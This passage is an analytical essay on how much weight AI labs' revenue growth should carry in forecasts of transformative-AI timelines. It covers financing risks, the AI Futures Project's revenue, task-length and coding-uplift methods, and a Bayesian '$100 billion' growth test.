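Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to this risk. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes a $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter largely to computing costs, but those costs were well below revenue. Most of an even larger loss in the first half of the year came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes, which used no cash.

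OpenAI has less room for a slowdown. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, 15 times its run rate. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about as much as its run rate in November. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. If OpenAI couldn't raise enough money, it would have to cut research or stop expanding. Its models might then fall behind, and more customers would leave, which would lower revenue and make it even harder to raise money.

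The damage could spread, because other companies build the data centers and borrow against the labs' promises to pay. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) describes $321.4 billion of Anthropic leases that had not started by the end of June. The cloud companies have less spare cash than they used to. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five of them would soon invest more than their businesses brought in.

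An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported, partly because investors doubted whether AI spending would pay off. Epoch AI's optimistic article on financing came out in August, before this decline. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and lenders may demand higher interest or more protection. Anthropic still sold shares to the public in November, so funding was still available.

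Even if investment stopped growing, capacity would keep rising for years, because new chips would add to the existing stock. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, the world's capacity would grow about 1.8× in 2027, 1.6× in 2028 and 1.5× in 2029. If the two labs kept their share of that capacity and earned the same amount per chip, their revenue would reach about $550 billion a year by late 2029, compared with $3.5 trillion if it tripled every year.

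## How much weight revenue should carry in AI timelines

Shortages of chips, power or money could slow AI revenue growth, but they don't clearly rule out several more years of tripling. Forecasters therefore have to decide how far to trust the revenue trend when measures of AI ability suggest a different date. Several forecasters agree that another year of rapid growth should make early dates for transformative AI seem more likely. How much more likely depends on whether revenue would have grown that fast even if transformative AI were further off.

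### Revenue against measures of ability

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post about its forecasting model, Kokotajlo gave revenue extrapolation some weight but trusted it less than the model. A reader asked why he trusted it less, since revenue seemed much harder to game than benchmark scores or counts of computing power. Revenue also seemed to the reader to have a clearer threshold, because revenue as large as GDP would clearly indicate AGI.

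Lifland replied that revenue extrapolation is a useful exercise but provides much less evidence than the model. Extrapolating OpenAI's revenue gives a different date from extrapolating Nvidia's. Lifland's main objection was that a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes constant growth, while startups usually slow down a lot as they grow. Without the straight line, a forecaster needs another way to predict revenue growth. The record of past companies would imply that AGI never arrives, so the remaining option is to predict what AI will be able to do, and a forecaster who has to do that can extrapolate ability directly instead of revenue.

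Lifland also denied that revenue has the clearer threshold, and rated METR's task lengths about as good or slightly better. The proposed thresholds span slightly fewer years for task length than for revenue. In the same post, Kokotajlo wondered whether automating coding would take an AI that can usually complete one-month tasks or one that can complete 100-year tasks, which are 1,200 times longer. In the first-quarter 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, he estimated that task lengths were doubling every four months. At that rate, AI would take about 3.4 years to go from one-month to 100-year tasks. Revenue that triples every year takes 4.2 years to grow from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, which is roughly the range of proposed thresholds. Both thresholds are guesses, and forecasters revise them. In that same update, Kokotajlo cut the required task length from three years to one year because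 he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

Revenue is easier to keep measuring than task lengths, though. METR has to write longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them, and Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 this would become too expensive to continue. Anthropic now has to publish its revenue every quarter. Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Lifland but did not think revenue was much worse than task lengths. He favored a weighted mix of the two.

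### How the AI Futures Project uses revenue

The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project added revenue to task lengths and coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to a lab's programmers. The revenue method dates the Automated Coder in four steps:

1. Fit an exponential curve that relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Guess how much revenue that company will have when the Automated Coder arrives.
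3. Use the curve to convert this revenue into an index score.
4. Simulate when AI will reach the score, allowing for growth in computing power and for AI's own help with research.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the guess in the second step is $500 billion a year. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion. The index stood at 161 and was rising 15 points a year. The project's forecasters assumed that revenue was growing 5× to 7× a year, so at 6× the calculation is:

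index points needed = 15 × ln(500 / 65) / ln(6) = 17

With a revenue guess of $500 billion, the Automated Coder would arrive at an index score of about 178, in autumn 2027. A guess of $5 trillion would move the date to around the start of 2029. If a slowdown in data center construction cut the index's growth to 10 points a year, the $500 billion date would move to spring 2028. A forecaster who extrapolated revenue over time could not include that slowdown.

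The project acknowledges that revenue growth also depends on the share of its chips that a lab uses to serve customers and the profit it makes on them, but the curve leaves both out. An increase in either can raise revenue without any improvement in AI. The forecasters tried to allow for this by assuming slower growth than Anthropic's 10×, and their range looks about right for the leading company's revenue. That revenue grew at a pace of about 5× a year, from about $21 billion at the end of 2025, when OpenAI led, to $81 billion ten months later, when Anthropic did.

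Revenue has no direct role from the Automated Coder onward. The model estimates how much AI speeds up coding at each level of ability, how good it becomes at choosing experiments, and how quickly research advances as a result. The August version also allows for the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods, which makes a very rapid takeoff less likely.

Adding revenue moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo accepted the model's date for the Automated Coder, with a little more confidence because all three methods gave similar answers. He then moved it one month earlier, because events were unfolding at about 75% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland still preferred a later date than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.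 A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Each one estimates how capable AI must be to automate coding, but the model converts all three estimates into dates using the same projections of computing power and research staff. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the LessWrong version of the post, those projections had not changed since December 2025. If the projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

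### Why coding uplift gets more weight

The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update quoted its weight in Kokotajlo's version of the model as 49.9%, which leaves about half for revenue and task lengths together. If revenue had a quarter of the weight, and new data cut the revenue method's chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 from 50% to 20%, the overall chance would fall by only 7.5 percentage points.

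The simplest uplift forecast assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes programmers at the leading labs 2× as fast, the gain doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20×. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

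The endpoint of an uplift forecast is easier to justify than a revenue threshold, because uplift directly measures how much of the coding AI does, but the starting point is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4×, which may well be an overestimate. Starting from 1.04× gives a date in spring 2030, while starting from 4× gives autumn 2027. Errors in today's revenue move a revenue forecast by only a month or two if growth is constant.

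Another reader objected that making programmers faster is different from replacing them, since a manager with no coding experience may still be unable to direct an AI to write code. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the size of the speedup shows how close AI is to doing all the coding. That is plausible, but the last tasks could take much longer to automate than we would expect from the trend.

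### When revenue comes too late

If Kokotajlo's forecasts are right, AI will automate a lab's coding while revenue is still far below most of the proposed thresholds. The same reader quoted his median for the Automated Coder as October 2027 under the uplift method, and an overall median of November 2028 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue keeps tripling, it will be about $390 billion on the first date and $1.2 trillion on the second, or 2% and 6% of the $20 trillion wage bill for remote work. Revenue would not reach the full $20 trillion until mid-2031, so someone waiting for it to cross that threshold would recognize expert-level AI more than two and a half years late.

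A lower threshold helps only a little. In a comment on the first-quarter update, a member of the AI Futures Project suggested that revenue might be a useful guide if AI coding revenue seemed about to pass the combined income of all software engineers, which is roughly $1.8 trillion. The two labs' revenue from all sources would be about a fifth of that in October 2027.

Slow adoption accounts for part of the delay, as it did after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If the lag were constant, revenue would grow at the same rate as without it, and the forecaster could easily correct for it by subtracting a few months from the date. This correction fails if AI starts to improve much faster but customers take as long as before to adopt it.

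That could happen if a lab automated its own research first. Epoch AI looked for signs of this among 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Still, the extra output earns OpenAI nothing until it leads to a product that customers pay more for.

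Revenue can also grow through adoption alone, without much progress in AI. One reader of the August update trusted the revenue method least, because much of the year's AI revenue came from business trials and from computing deals that suppliers helped to finance. This criticism fits Nvidia better than the labs, because Nvidia's customers buy chips partly with money raised from investors, whereas Anthropic sells to thousands of large businesses.

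### A test at $100 billion

These problems matter less if forecasters use revenue to compare explanations rather than to predict a date. One commenter on the December 2025 post suggested looking for unusually persistent growth, such as revenue that still grows more than 2× a year at a level like $100 billion. Most successful startups slow down after a short burst of growth because few keep dramatically improving their products after the first success. An AI company that kept growing this fast would probably be releasing one successful product after another. That could mean either that today's models have more economic potential than people realize or that the company is making real progress toward transformative AI.

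The test also avoids part of the sceptics' objection that a trend needs a cause, because it doesn't assume that a trend will continue. It only requires both sides to say in advance how likely another year of doubling is. A comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* illustrates the objection with a joke chart in *The Economist* that predicts when a 14-bladed razor will go on sale.

Nvidia has already passed this test. The commenter Aaron Staley points out that it kept doubling its revenue after reaching $100 billion a year. Its growth also fell below 2× for a year and then recovered, so one failure may not mean much. However, the commenter who proposed the test preferred companies that sell AI to its final users, and Nvidia mostly sells to those who build the data centers.

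Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet completed a year with a combined run rate above $100 billion. Their run rate was $105 billion in August 2026, so they would pass the test if it more than doubled, to over $210 billion, by August 2027. Reaching that from $130 billion at the end of October 2026 requires growth of about 1.8× a year.

Some sceptics have set a much higher bar. *Invitation for bets* offers a $20 charity bet that Anthropic will earn less than $257 billion during 2027, half of the $514 billion that its past growth would imply. To earn $257 billion, Anthropic would have to grow about 4.9× a year from its October run rate, the same pace at which it was growing that month. If its revenue only tripled each year, it would earn about $180 billion, and the sceptic would win the bet even though such growth would be strong evidence against a typical slowdown.

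### The test as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule shows how far the result should change a forecaster's mind. Let "sustained growth" mean that the labs' combined revenue grows at least 2× a year on average until it reaches $20 trillion. The probability of sustained growth after a pass is:

(prior × chance of a pass if growth is sustained) / overall chance of a pass

The probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of sustained growth, which is low because large companies rarely keep doubling. The labs have an 80% chance of passing if growth is sustained and a 15% chance if it isn't. The 80% figure isn't higher because a chip shortage or deep price cuts, for example, could cause a bad year.

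The overall chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.28. Sustained growth accounts for 0.16 of this, so a pass raises its probability from 20% to 0.16 / 0.28, or about 57%. The overall chance of a failure is 0.72, of which sustained growth accounts for 0.04, so a failure lowers its probability to 0.04 / 0.72, or about 6%.

The next table shows the results for other inputs.

| Prior chance of sustained growth | Chance of a pass if growth is sustained | Chance of a pass if it isn't | After a pass | After a failure |
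|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 80% | 15% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% | 84% | 19% |
| 20% | 95% | 15% | 61% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |

The prior matters a great deal, and forecasters can defend very different ones. Someone relying on the record of large companies might choose 5% or less. Lindy's law, the default rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gave 47% for another 4.6 years of tripling. A pass would raise that prior to 83%.

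The chance of a pass without sustained growth matters just as much, and 15% is probably too low for the first year. Suppose revenue is now growing at 2.4× a year and its growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumed. Revenue would still reach about $240 billion in August 2027, above the $210 billion needed to pass, but would take decades to reach $20 trillion. A forecaster who expects that kind of slowdown should therefore also expect a pass. If the chance of a pass without sustained growth is 40%, a pass raises the probability of sustained growth only from 20% to 33%.

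The second year would be more informative. On the same slowing path, revenue would grow only about 1.7× between August 2027 and August 2028, so the labs would fail the test. If the chance of a pass without sustained growth is 40% in the first year and 15% in the second, two passes raise the probability of sustained growth from 20% to 73%. A pass followed by a failure lowers it to 11%. These figures assume the two results are otherwise independent, which they may not be. For instance, if one boom in office agents lifted revenue in both years, the second pass would be weaker evidence.

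Forecasters should avoid counting the same progress twice. Revenue grows partly because models improve, so a forecaster who has already shortened their timelines because of benchmark results should have expected some of the revenue growth. For them, revenue is new evidence only to the extent that it differs from what one would predict from the benchmarks.

Even if sustained growth is likely, transformative AI may not be. Suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is 70% if growth is sustained and 15% if it isn't, the latter because AI could transform the economy without earning much revenue. With the original 20% prior for sustained growth, the overall chance of transformative AI is 26%. A pass that raises the probability of sustained growth to 57% raises that chance to 46%, and a pass that raises it to only 33% gives a 33% chance. A failure that lowers the probability of sustained growth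 to 6% still leaves an 18% chance of transformative AI.
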